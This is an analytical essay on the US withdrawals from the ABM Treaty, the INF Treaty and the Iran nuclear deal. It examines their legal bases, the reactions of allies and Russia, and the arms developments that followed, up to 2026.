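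The two sides later gave different accounts of why the talks failed. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Putin complained that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty, but the Americans would discuss only how to leave it together. Rumsfeld, by then Bush's defense secretary, said the administration had made several proposals, though he admitted that it had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw jointly. The November call shows that Bush did offer to stay for a while, but his offer would have suspended the treaty's limits on testing without replacing them, so Putin's complaint was largely fair.

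A joint exit would have suited Washington, because the two parties to a treaty can end it by agreement at any time without giving a reason. Kuchins points out that it offered Putin nothing. If the treaty was going to end either way, he was better off letting the Americans take responsibility.

### The exit note and Article XV

On December 13 the United States sent identical notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, four successors of the Soviet Union. In the note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States invoked Article XV, which made the treaty unlimited in duration but let either party leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Most arms control treaties have a similar clause.

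| What Article XV required | What the United States supplied |
|---|---|
| A decision that "extraordinary events" had occurred | Since 1972 various states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction; some had shown that they would use them against the United States; several states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones |
| A connection between the events and the treaty's subject | A conclusion that the country had to develop, test and deploy missile defenses for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies |
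| Jeopardy to the party's supreme interests | An assertion that the events directly threatened US territory and security |
| Six months' notice, with a statement of the events | A note dated December 13, 2001, effective six months later |

The note met the formal requirements but described events vaguely, naming no country, group or missile test. It mostly described a trend over three decades, and the Clinton administration had concluded from much the same trend that the treaty needed amending. The one recent item, a demonstrated willingness to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, presumably referred to the attacks of September 11, which Bush mentioned in his speech that day. The hijackers had used airliners, which no missile defense could have stopped. The growth of foreign missile programs was the stronger ground for withdrawal because it was plainly related to the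 treaty's subject.

Earlier that year, Bush had seemed to be preparing a different argument. Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, observed that Bush's May speech about how far the world had changed since 1972 would fit the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances. Hungary relied on that doctrine in the Danube case and lost. Withdrawal under Article XV was much easier to justify, because the withdrawing party itself decided whether its interests were in jeopardy. The treaty had a standing commission to discuss compliance, but it did not assign anyone to review a decision to withdraw.

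In replies published with Kirgis's article, international lawyers debated whether a court could have reviewed the US withdrawal. André de Hoogh recalled that North Korea had announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons and has a nearly identical withdrawal clause. The United States, Britain and Russia had questioned whether its reasons qualified. De Hoogh thought that a court with jurisdiction could interpret "extraordinary events" like any other treaty term. David Sloss, who had worked on the North Korean case in the US government, replied that the three governments had applied political pressure but, as he remembered it, had never denied North Korea's legal right to judge its own interests.

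De Hoogh may have had the better reading of the text, since a clause that requires a statement of events seems to imply that there are some. This made no practical difference because, as he acknowledged, the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, leaving Russia almost no prospect of getting a case heard. Putin also did not contest the right to leave. Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats met the treaty's standard but conceded that this was a "nice legal argument" unlikely to stop the president. Representative Dennis Kucinich's lawsuit concerned Congress's role, not Article XV.

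### The administration's case and its critics

Bush argued mainly that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended. In his view, the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was becoming a partner, so the two countries no longer needed to guarantee their safety by leaving themselves open to destruction. The dangers now came from terrorists and hostile states, and a leader with a handful of missiles might use them for blackmail or might not be deterred. Bush said he could not keep the United States in a treaty that prevented it from building an effective defense against these threats.

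According to Boese's *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's missile defense program, said leaving the treaty would let the Pentagon try out new sensors (such as a ship's radar tracking long-range missiles), work with allies, and deploy a system as soon as one was ready. Outside the administration, the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense and Cooperation Must Top the Agenda at the Bush-Putin Summit* objected that the treaty let Russia veto particular American projects. Rumsfeld thought relations with Russia would improve once this "sticking point" was gone. To reassure Russia, Bush had promised in November to cut deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said the defenses were not directed at Russia or China.

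Critics mostly disputed the urgency of withdrawing. Biden and Senator Carl Levin said that the treaty did not yet prevent any test the program needed. When the withdrawal took effect, Senator Jack Reed said that the technologies that would have violated the treaty were "mere concepts" and years away. Even the silos that the Pentagon began building in Alaska that summer would have been legal if they were only for testing. Biden and Levin added that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the least likely threat to the country, and that money spent defending against it would not be available for more likely threats. They also expected new arms races, particularly in Asia.

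The withdrawal also raised concerns about precedent. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, asked why other countries should abide by their agreements if one country did not. Two weeks before Bush's notice, the UN General Assembly voted 82 to 5 to support preserving the treaty, but 62 countries abstained. Allied governments said very little in public afterward, which a European diplomat attributed to resignation rather than support.

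Later events partly supported both sides' arguments. Putin had said that hostile states were never likely to have long-range missiles, but North Korea tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in 2017, so the administration was right that the threat would grow. However, the test came 15 years after the treaty ended, which suggests that there had been time in 2001 to keep negotiating. The North Korean threat is also a better argument for amending the treaty than for ending it, because the amendments Clinton proposed would have permitted a defense against a small attack.

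### START II and the Moscow Treaty

Putin responded to the US decision to leave the treaty with a restrained televised statement, though many specialists had predicted that leaving would cause a crisis in relations with Russia. Russia's UN ambassador circulated the statement that week (Lavrov (2001), in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). Putin called the decision "mistaken" but not unexpected. He said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had the means to get past missile defenses, and he asked for a legally binding agreement on cuts in offensive weapons.

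Kuchins gives several reasons for the mild tone. The American economy was more than 20 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, so Russia could not afford an arms race. Putin wanted Western help modernizing Russia's economy, and he saw Islamist militants to the south as a more immediate danger than NATO. A loud protest would also have reminded Russians that he had passed up Clinton's offer. Some Russian officials doubted there was much to respond to yet, and Ivanov called the American defenses "virtual".

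Russia did carry out one threat, which was to leave START II. That treaty, signed by George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin in January 1993, would have limited each country to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, delayed approval for seven years and then attached conditions. Article 2 of its law of April 2000, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would count as an extraordinary event entitling Russia to leave START II. In effect, the Duma used START II's supreme-interests clause to protect the ABM Treaty. The law also kept START II from taking effect until the United States approved a set of 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty, which it never did.

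On June 14, 2002, one day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound to refrain from actions that would defeat START II's purpose. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese 2002) calls the step more symbolic than substantive, because START II had never been in force. That is legally right, but it probably understates the loss. START II's main achievement had been its ban on multiple-warhead missiles, which are dangerous and tempting targets. Russia could now keep its old ones in service and build new ones, which was cheaper than replacing them with single-warhead missiles. A State Department spokesman said that Bush was "not terribly concerned".

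By then the two presidents had signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty of May 24, 2002. Bush had resisted putting the planned cuts in a formal treaty, but Putin had pressed for one. It required each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by December 31, 2012. The limit applied only on that day, when the treaty was due to expire. The treaty left out much of what earlier agreements contained. It had no verification system of its own and relied on the 1991 START treaty, which was due to expire in 2009. It did not require either side to destroy any warheads, so the United States could store those it removed and redeploy them later.

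Bush told the Senate that he and Putin wanted the Moscow Treaty to be a binding document that would outlast both their presidencies. Yet either country could leave on three months' notice, half what the ABM Treaty required, without citing extraordinary events. John Holum, a former US arms control official whom Kuchins quotes, explained that Putin had almost no leverage. Russia was going to cut its forces anyway for lack of money, and its one real bargaining chip, consent to changes in the ABM Treaty, lost its value once Bush gave notice of withdrawal. The Moscow Treaty lasted until New START replaced it in 2011.

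### Whether the exit caused an arms race

Putin's account changed over the years. In a speech on March 1, 2018, he said that Russia had been working on advanced weapons ever since the American withdrawal (TASS, *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). He showed videos of several, including a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a hypersonic missile (WHYY, *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can’t be intercepted*, 2018). In October 2021 he went further and said that an arms race had started after the United States left the treaty, according to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, *'Arms race underway' since US pullout from ABM Treaty two decades ago*, 2021).

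The size of the American system counts against this claim. The Pentagon first planned to have six silos in Alaska by September 2004, one of them a spare. By the end of 2017 it had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. That is fewer than half the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site, although the treaty would not have allowed them in those places or to defend the whole country. Russia could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads under New START. Since the military would probably fire several interceptors at each incoming warhead, 44 could defend against a small North Korean attack but not a Russian one. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* also judged that the defenses would not be effective against Russia's arsenal.

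The dates also do not fit the simple version of Putin's story. At the Kremlin dinner in June 2000, 18 months before Bush's notice, Putin told Clinton that a "frantic search" for countermeasures was already under way. Soviet engineers began working on hypersonic gliders in the 1980s, in response to President Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Putin presented the Sarmat heavy missile in his 2018 speech, 17 days before a presidential election. It succeeds aging Soviet missiles that Russia would have had to replace or retire in any case.

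But these dates are weaker evidence than they appear. The Russians were looking for countermeasures in 2000 because the United States was planning defenses that the treaty prohibited. If the United States had stayed in the treaty and kept to its limits, Russia would have had less to counter. New weapons also take a decade or more to develop, so Russian planners had to prepare for the defenses the United States might build by the 2020s, which no agreement limited after 2002. They worried less about the 44 interceptors than about a larger system combined with a first strike. If American nuclear and precision conventional weapons destroyed most of Russia's missiles on the ground, even a modest defense might stop the rest.

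American plans kept changing. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, aimed at Iran. Bush told Putin that year that he "didn't realize the harshness of your reaction", according to transcripts of their talks quoted by the National Security Archive (2025). In 2009 President Barack Obama replaced that plan with interceptors on ships and at sites in Romania and Poland, originally meant to stop shorter-range missiles. In 2018 Putin said the system included five cruisers and 30 destroyers, in a passage reproduced by US-Russia Accord. Two years later one of those destroyers shot down a target built to imitate an intercontinental missile, a test that Article V of the treaty would have banned.

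The withdrawal seems to have influenced what kinds of weapons Russia built more than how many. Both countries' deployed strategic warheads fell in number for most of the next two decades, whereas the theory behind the treaty implies that large missile defenses would have made them rise. But Russia's nuclear-powered drone, which crosses an ocean underwater, makes little sense except as a way around missile defenses, and its Sarmat missile carries multiple warheads, which START II would have banned on land-based missiles. Russia's conditions might have kept START II from taking effect even without the withdrawal, however, and relations worsened for many reasons besides missile defense, including NATO's expansion and the war in Iraq. This evidence falls well short of showing that the withdrawal started an arms race.

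Russia's worry that US missile defenses would grow has looked more reasonable since 2025. For more than 20 years after leaving the treaty, the United States had a policy of defending itself against small attacks and relying on deterrence against Russia. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered plans for a shield, including interceptors in space, against attacks by any adversary, even those with arsenals close to America's own. In May he put the cost of the project, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion, and in July Congress provided a first installment of about $25 billion. In January 2026 he cited the project as a reason for the United States to acquire Greenland. Powell's assurance in 2001 that the defenses were not directed at Moscow was one administration's policy, and no treaty required later presidents to keep it.

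## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2018–2019

The United States formally justified leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by accusing Russia of breaking it, an accusation it had not made about the ABM Treaty when it left that agreement 17 years earlier. President Barack Obama's administration announced in 2014 that Russia was violating the INF Treaty. President Donald Trump's administration made the same finding, suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left it on August 2. Of the major US withdrawals since 2001, this one least fits the pattern of a new government abandoning an inherited agreement, because the previous government had already concluded that Russia was violating it.

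### What the treaty banned and how inspectors checked

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometers. From Soviet territory it could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States, and Europeans wondered whether the United States would retaliate for an attack on them if doing so put its own cities at risk. In 1979 NATO decided both to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to offer talks on limiting such weapons. Nearly 3 million Europeans protested against the missiles in October 1983. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived that year, and returned in 1985. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev in effect accepted President Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal that neither side have any such missiles.

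The treaty they signed that December banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles launched from ships or aircraft remained legal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), no earlier treaty had banned a category of weapon that both countries had already deployed and considered vital.

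Under earlier treaties, each side had checked on the other mainly by satellite. The INF Treaty also let inspectors visit listed bases, storage and repair sites, and some factories, and let each country run a permanent monitoring post outside one of the other's missile plants. The ban had no end date, but the inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two countries finished destroying the banned missiles. After that, each country still had its own intelligence, and either could convene the Special Verification Commission to discuss compliance.

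US intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a prohibited missile by the mid-2000s. The end of inspections may have made this easier, but inspectors had only ever been allowed to visit the listed sites, so they might have missed it anyway.

### The 9M729 missile

Russia allegedly used an exception in the treaty that let either country test a naval or air-launched missile from land if it used a fixed launcher meant only for testing. Daniel Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had first fired a new cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometers. That would have been legal for a naval missile. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance under 500 kilometers, which would have been legal for a short-range one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile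 that could fly farther than the treaty allowed.

This helps explain why the United States took so long to object. It noticed the tests in 2008, briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and made its accusation public in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which was before the Senate in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state who handled the dispute, replied that analysts had not known until late in the test series that the missile was ground-launched.

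Russian officials denied any violation and complained that the Americans offered no details. After Washington publicly named the 9M729 in November 2017, they acknowledged that the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometers in a test at its maximum range. By then Russia had begun deploying it. According to *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), the United States later told its allies that Russia had deployed four battalions.

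Russia also made three accusations of its own:

- **Target missiles.** The United States tested its missile defenses against targets that flew about 1,000 kilometers. It replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.
- **Armed drones.** Russia said these met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States replied that a drone returns to base and flies again.
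- **Launchers in Romania.** An American missile defense site there, operational since 2016, used a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The United States said the land version lacked the software and equipment to do so.

The Congressional Research Service found that the treaty's wording supported the US position on the launchers too, but thought Russia would be hard to convince because the treaty did not require any visible difference between the two versions. Russia's worry came to look less far-fetched after the US Army developed Typhon, a mobile launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawks from land. This does not show that the Romanian launchers could have fired Tomahawks.

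The United States never published its test data, so outsiders had to take much of its case on trust. The best public evidence that it was sound is probably the reaction of American allies. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". That December the foreign ministers of all NATO members endorsed the American finding outright, although many of their governments badly wanted the treaty to survive.

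The White House counted more than 30 meetings between the two countries over nearly six years. The Special Verification Commission, which had not met since 2000, convened in November 2016 and December 2017 without result. One precedent for patience was the dispute over a Soviet radar that the United States declared a violation of the ABM Treaty in January 1984. The Soviets denied the violation, stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. However, the half-built radar was of little military use, whereas Russian troops already had the 9M729.

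Russia had also long shown that it disliked the treaty. Its defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. Russia could then have used the withdrawal clause. Staying in while building the missile spared it the blame for ending the treaty and, for some years, an American response. If the accusation is right, Vladimir Putin's government was the first to abandon the INF Treaty, and no change of government in Moscow prompted it.

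### From the announcement to the exit

For most of its first two years, the Trump administration tried to save the treaty. On December 8, 2017, the 30th anniversary of the signing, it announced a strategy of further talks, penalties on the firms that made the 9M729, and research on an American equivalent. The treaty banned only production and flight tests, so the research was legal, and the administration promised to stop it if Russia complied. A senior State Department official called the treaty a "pillar of international security and stability".

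On October 20, 2018, Trump said that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty, and said the United States would have to develop the missiles it banned. His national security adviser, John Bolton, took the message to Moscow three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the announcement surprised many observers. It also reportedly dismayed European governments.

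On December 4, 2018, after meeting NATO's foreign ministers, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. Until then, the United States would not test, produce or deploy anything the treaty banned.

The two sides met in Geneva on January 15, 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the Americans would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy every 9M729 and its launchers. Their technical objection was sound, because looking at a parked cruise missile does not reveal how far it can fly. But by rejecting the whole exchange, they also passed up a chance to answer Russia's most plausible complaint. Russia still showed a 9M729 canister to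 foreign military attachés on January 23, though no NATO country sent anyone.

On February 2 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note from the American Society of International Law, reprints the State Department's statement. The department based the suspension on Russia's material breach and on customary international law. It based the withdrawal on the supreme-interests clause, Article XV, whose wording closely resembles that of the ABM Treaty's clause. The "extraordinary events" it cited were Russia's continued violations, a much more specific reason than the one Washington had given in 2001.

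Suspension took effect at once, freeing the United States from a ban that Russia was ignoring. PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, notes that Washington wanted to develop conventional missiles in the banned range. But suspension would not end the treaty, and it depended on a breach that Russia denied. Withdrawal under Article XV would end the treaty whether or not anyone accepted the American evidence, because each party could decide for itself whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy, as under the ABM Treaty.

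The United States avoided two objections by using the treaty's withdrawal clause rather than relying on material breach alone. Ending the treaty for breach might have required the agreement of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had also inherited the Soviet Union's place in it. Pompeo's 60-day deadline was also a month shorter than the Vienna Convention's usual notice period.

In a statement carried by The Moscow Times (2019), the United States said it could revoke its notice within the six-month notice period and would consider doing so if Russia complied. The suspension seems to have made little difference to testing, since the Pentagon scheduled its first flight of a new cruise missile for August, just after the exit.

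Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, but in the defense act for 2019 it had expressed the view that Russia was in material breach and that the United States was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. Several Democratic senators introduced a bill to withhold money for new missiles until, among other conditions, the administration could name an ally formally willing to host them.

### How allies, Russia and China responded

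NATO publicly supported the United States throughout. On February 1 its members declared that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the end of the treaty. In June their defense ministers added that they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Pompeo's two months of consultation probably helped, since the same governments had reacted badly to much the same decision in October.

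Their unease remained. German Chancellor Angela Merkel told a conference in Munich that the withdrawal was "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. She added that the United States and Russia had canceled a treaty essentially designed for Europe, and "we are left sitting there."

Putin suspended Russia's participation on the same day as the United States and promised a "symmetrical" response. He endorsed work on a new land-based hypersonic missile but said Russia should not be drawn into an expensive arms race. His foreign ministry said responsibility for the consequences lay "fully and squarely" with Washington. China regretted the American decision and refused to join a wider version of the treaty.

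After the treaty ended, Putin offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected this almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin suggested inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of the American sites in Romania and Poland.

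Russia proposed a different version in December 2021, under which neither it nor the United States would station such missiles abroad, or at home within range of the other's territory. This would have kept American missiles out of Europe but let Russia keep its own pointed at European cities, because missiles of this range cannot reach the United States from western Russia. The United States said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits, but it broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

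### Deployments since the treaty ended

The United States has sent its new missiles mainly to Asia and the Pacific. The army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. It deployed Typhon to Japan that September, over China's objections (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). In February 2026 Washington said it would send more launchers to the Philippines. That September the Japanese government said a Typhon system would stay on Okinawa indefinitely (DeCamp, 2026, *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*). The mayor of the town that hosts the base called this "totally unacceptable".

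US missile plans for Europe have changed with the administration. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would temporarily station Typhon in Germany until Europeans had developed their own missiles. The second Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026, when it decided to withdraw thousands of troops (Höller, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*, 2026). One reason may have been Pentagon concern about provoking Russia, according to a media report cited in ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026). In July 2026 Germany arranged to buy Tomahawks and launchers. Internal documents give 2031 as the date of the first delivery, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). No treaty covered the original plan, so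 the new administration could drop it without giving notice.

Russia ended its moratorium on August 4, 2025. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for it had disappeared, citing the deployments in the Philippines and Australia and the planned deployment in Germany, which Washington later shelved. The moratorium had not restrained Russia much. More than eight months before ending it, Russia had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. By September 2026 it had done so three times, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026), and Ukrainian intelligence reported that Oreshnik units were in Belarus.

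Russia could probably have built something close to the Oreshnik even while fully complying with the treaty. *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) describes the missile as probably a modified Rubezh, or RS-26. Russia tested the Rubezh in 2012 and 2013, twice over about 2,000 kilometers and once over 5,800. The treaty classified a new ballistic missile by its longest test, so one flight beyond 5,500 kilometers was enough to take it outside the ban. Reagan's officials had admitted to the Senate in 1988 that this was possible.

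### Whether a new government abandoned the treaty

Obama and Trump agreed that Russia had violated the treaty but differed over how to respond. Obama's officials said the treaty still served American interests and that they wanted to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump's officials said the same until 2018. The decisive change came 21 months into Trump's presidency, so the 2016 election only partly explains it.

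Bolton's arrival is another part of the explanation. Before joining the administration in April 2018, he had argued that the United States should treat Russia's breach "as an opportunity to withdraw", since countries such as China, North Korea and Iran faced no limits. Trump announced the exit six months after Bolton started work. But other officials' views had hardened too. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, but shortly before Trump's announcement Mattis called the situation "untenable" and said that the United States would have to match Russia's missiles if Russia did not comply. Bolton's influence probably explains the timing and abruptness of the decision better than it explains the decision itself.

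China's role in the withdrawal is harder to judge. Trump named China in October 2018, but the formal notice in February 2019 mentioned only Russia. China had not signed the treaty and could not breach it, so its missiles could not justify a suspension. They might have qualified as "extraordinary events" under Article XV, but citing them would have undercut the American promise to reconsider if Russia complied. If the administration mainly wanted missiles to use against China, Russian compliance would not have solved its problem, and the promise meant little. Russia never tested it by complying. The deployments since then suggest that China mattered considerably, and Woody (2026), in *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China*, describes the army's missile upgrades as largely a response to China's arsenal. But Asian allies proved more willing to host the missiles than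 critics had predicted, so the locations may partly reflect where the army found willing hosts.

Critics of the withdrawal mostly accepted that Russia had cheated. Stephen Rademaker, a former arms control official, had told Congress years earlier that Russia "so clearly wants out" and that it alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. Others pointed out that the United States had no missile ready, so only Russia would benefit at first. They were right about the timing, since the Typhon missile system did not reach the Philippines until almost five years after the exit. They also argued that American ships and aircraft could already cover targets in China without violating the treaty.

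A Democratic president might well have stayed in the treaty longer, kept up the pressure on Russia and let Putin take the blame. It is less clear that the treaty would have survived. The Biden administration was willing to discuss new limits with Russia, but it also sent the Typhon missile system to the Philippines and promised it to Germany. The treaty would have prohibited both deployments. By then the missiles had support in both parties, which the withdrawal had lacked.

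## The Iran nuclear deal: the 2018 withdrawal and the attempts to save the deal

President Donald Trump announced on May 8, 2018, that the United States would leave the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, five months before he announced its exit from the INF Treaty. Unlike Russia under that treaty, Iran was keeping to its limits at the time, according to the inspectors who monitored it. The deal was an unsigned political commitment with no notice period, so a president could end US participation with a memorandum. The other parties tried to keep the deal going without the United States, and Iran continued to comply for about a year.

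### What Iran and the other powers exchanged

Centrifuges spin uranium as a gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactors usually run on fuel with less than 5% of this isotope, and bombs need about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. In 2013 US officials thought Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was two to three months.

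The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the deal's formal name, was the work of Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. US officials calculated that its limits would lengthen the breakout time to at least a year. These were the main ones, with some of the earlier figures taken from the Office of Senator Joe Manchin's *Overview of the Iran Deal*:

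| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years for the 5,060 |
| Highest enrichment level | About 20%, until an interim accord took effect in January 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | At least one year | At least 10 years |

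Iran also agreed to stop enriching at Fordow, an underground site, and to disable the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gained daily access to the main enrichment plant at Natanz and could monitor Iran's uranium mills for 25 years. Disputes over access to suspected undeclared sites could take up to 24 days to settle.

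The IAEA certified on January 16, 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and sanctions relief began the same day. The UN and the European Union lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States stopped applying many of its secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms for dealing with Iran, but kept its own ban on most trade with Iran, as well as sanctions over terrorism, weapons proliferation and human rights. *Possible U.S. Return to Iran Nuclear Agreement* (Katzman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports that the relief gave Iran access to about $125 billion held in foreign banks, and that most buyers of its oil went back to buying as much as they had in 2011.

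Both sides could reverse their concessions. Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them, and the US did not repeal its sanctions laws. In paragraph 26 of the deal, the US administration promised not to reimpose the lifted sanctions, and Iran warned that it would treat reimposition as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part".

### A deal the next president could revoke

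On March 9, 2015, while the talks were under way, 47 of the 54 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. In the letter, included in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter* from Senator Tom Cotton's office, they pointed out that President Barack Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain well beyond that. They warned that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any agreement that Congress had not approved.

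Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, answered the same day. According to Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Zarif Responds to Senate GOP Letter* (2015), he said that a change of administration does not release a state from its international obligations, and that revoking the agreement would be "a blatant violation of international law". He added that most US agreements in recent decades were "mere executive agreements" of the kind the senators were dismissing.

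Zarif stated the rule for binding agreements correctly, but the deal was not binding. The State Department confirmed this in November 2015 in a letter to Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, who had asked why the text sent to Congress had no signatures. It explained that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and reflected only "political commitments". Under US law, as Weybrecht (2015) explains in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, a successor could restore the sanctions using the same discretion under existing statutes that Obama had used to lift them. The senators had therefore been right about how easily a president could revoke the deal, and if anything had overstated its legal weight by calling it an executive agreement.

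Obama probably could not have given the deal a stronger legal form. In a full Senate, 34 opponents can defeat an Article II treaty, and 47 senators had signed the letter. An ordinary statute would have needed majorities in both chambers of Congress, which Republicans controlled.

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 gave Congress 60 days to review the deal, during which the president could not waive statutory sanctions. To stop the deal, opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then probably override a veto. The House voted 269 to 162 against a bill approving the deal, but in the Senate, the deal's supporters kept the disapproval resolution from coming to a final vote. The review period ended on September 17, 2015, without Congress approving or blocking the deal. This let the deal proceed but gave the next president no reason to think that Congress supported it.

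The best argument that the United States was nevertheless bound by the deal rests on Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on July 20, 2015. The resolution endorsed the deal and ended earlier UN sanctions. Its provisions ending the sanctions were plainly binding, but it only "calls upon" states to support the deal's implementation. The Congressional Research Service found that lawyers disagreed over whether that phrase creates an obligation, only urges states to act, or is deliberately ambiguous. The 2018 withdrawal probably broke no binding rule, but this is open to dispute.

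### Trump's reasons and the inspectors' findings

Trump had attacked the deal throughout his campaign, but his administration kept to it for more than a year. In July 2017 it certified to Congress that Iran was complying, and it renewed the sanctions waivers. On October 13, 2017, Trump declined to certify the deal again. He said the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had done in return, a ground the review act allowed him to use without alleging a violation. His decision gave Congress a fast-track procedure for restoring the sanctions by statute, but Congress did not use it. In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers for what he said was the last time and gave Britain, France and Germany until May 12 to agree on changes. Their talks with US officials did not produce enough to satisfy him.

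In his *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), Trump called the deal "defective at its core". He made several complaints:

- The main limits would expire, and Iran could then approach a bomb even while complying.
- Inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites.
- The deal did not cover ballistic missiles, or Iran's support for armed groups in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere.
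- Sanctions relief had given the regime billions of dollars to spend on both.
- Documents that Israel had published the week before proved that Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy.

UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) noted the next day that Trump had not accused Iran of breaking the deal. It quoted the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, confirming that Iran was implementing its commitments. In April, Pompeo, soon to be secretary of state, had told senators that he had seen no evidence of noncompliance. The *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Ceasing United States Participation* (2018), which Trump signed after his speech, did mention one actual violation. In 2016 Iran had twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Both times it had exported the excess.

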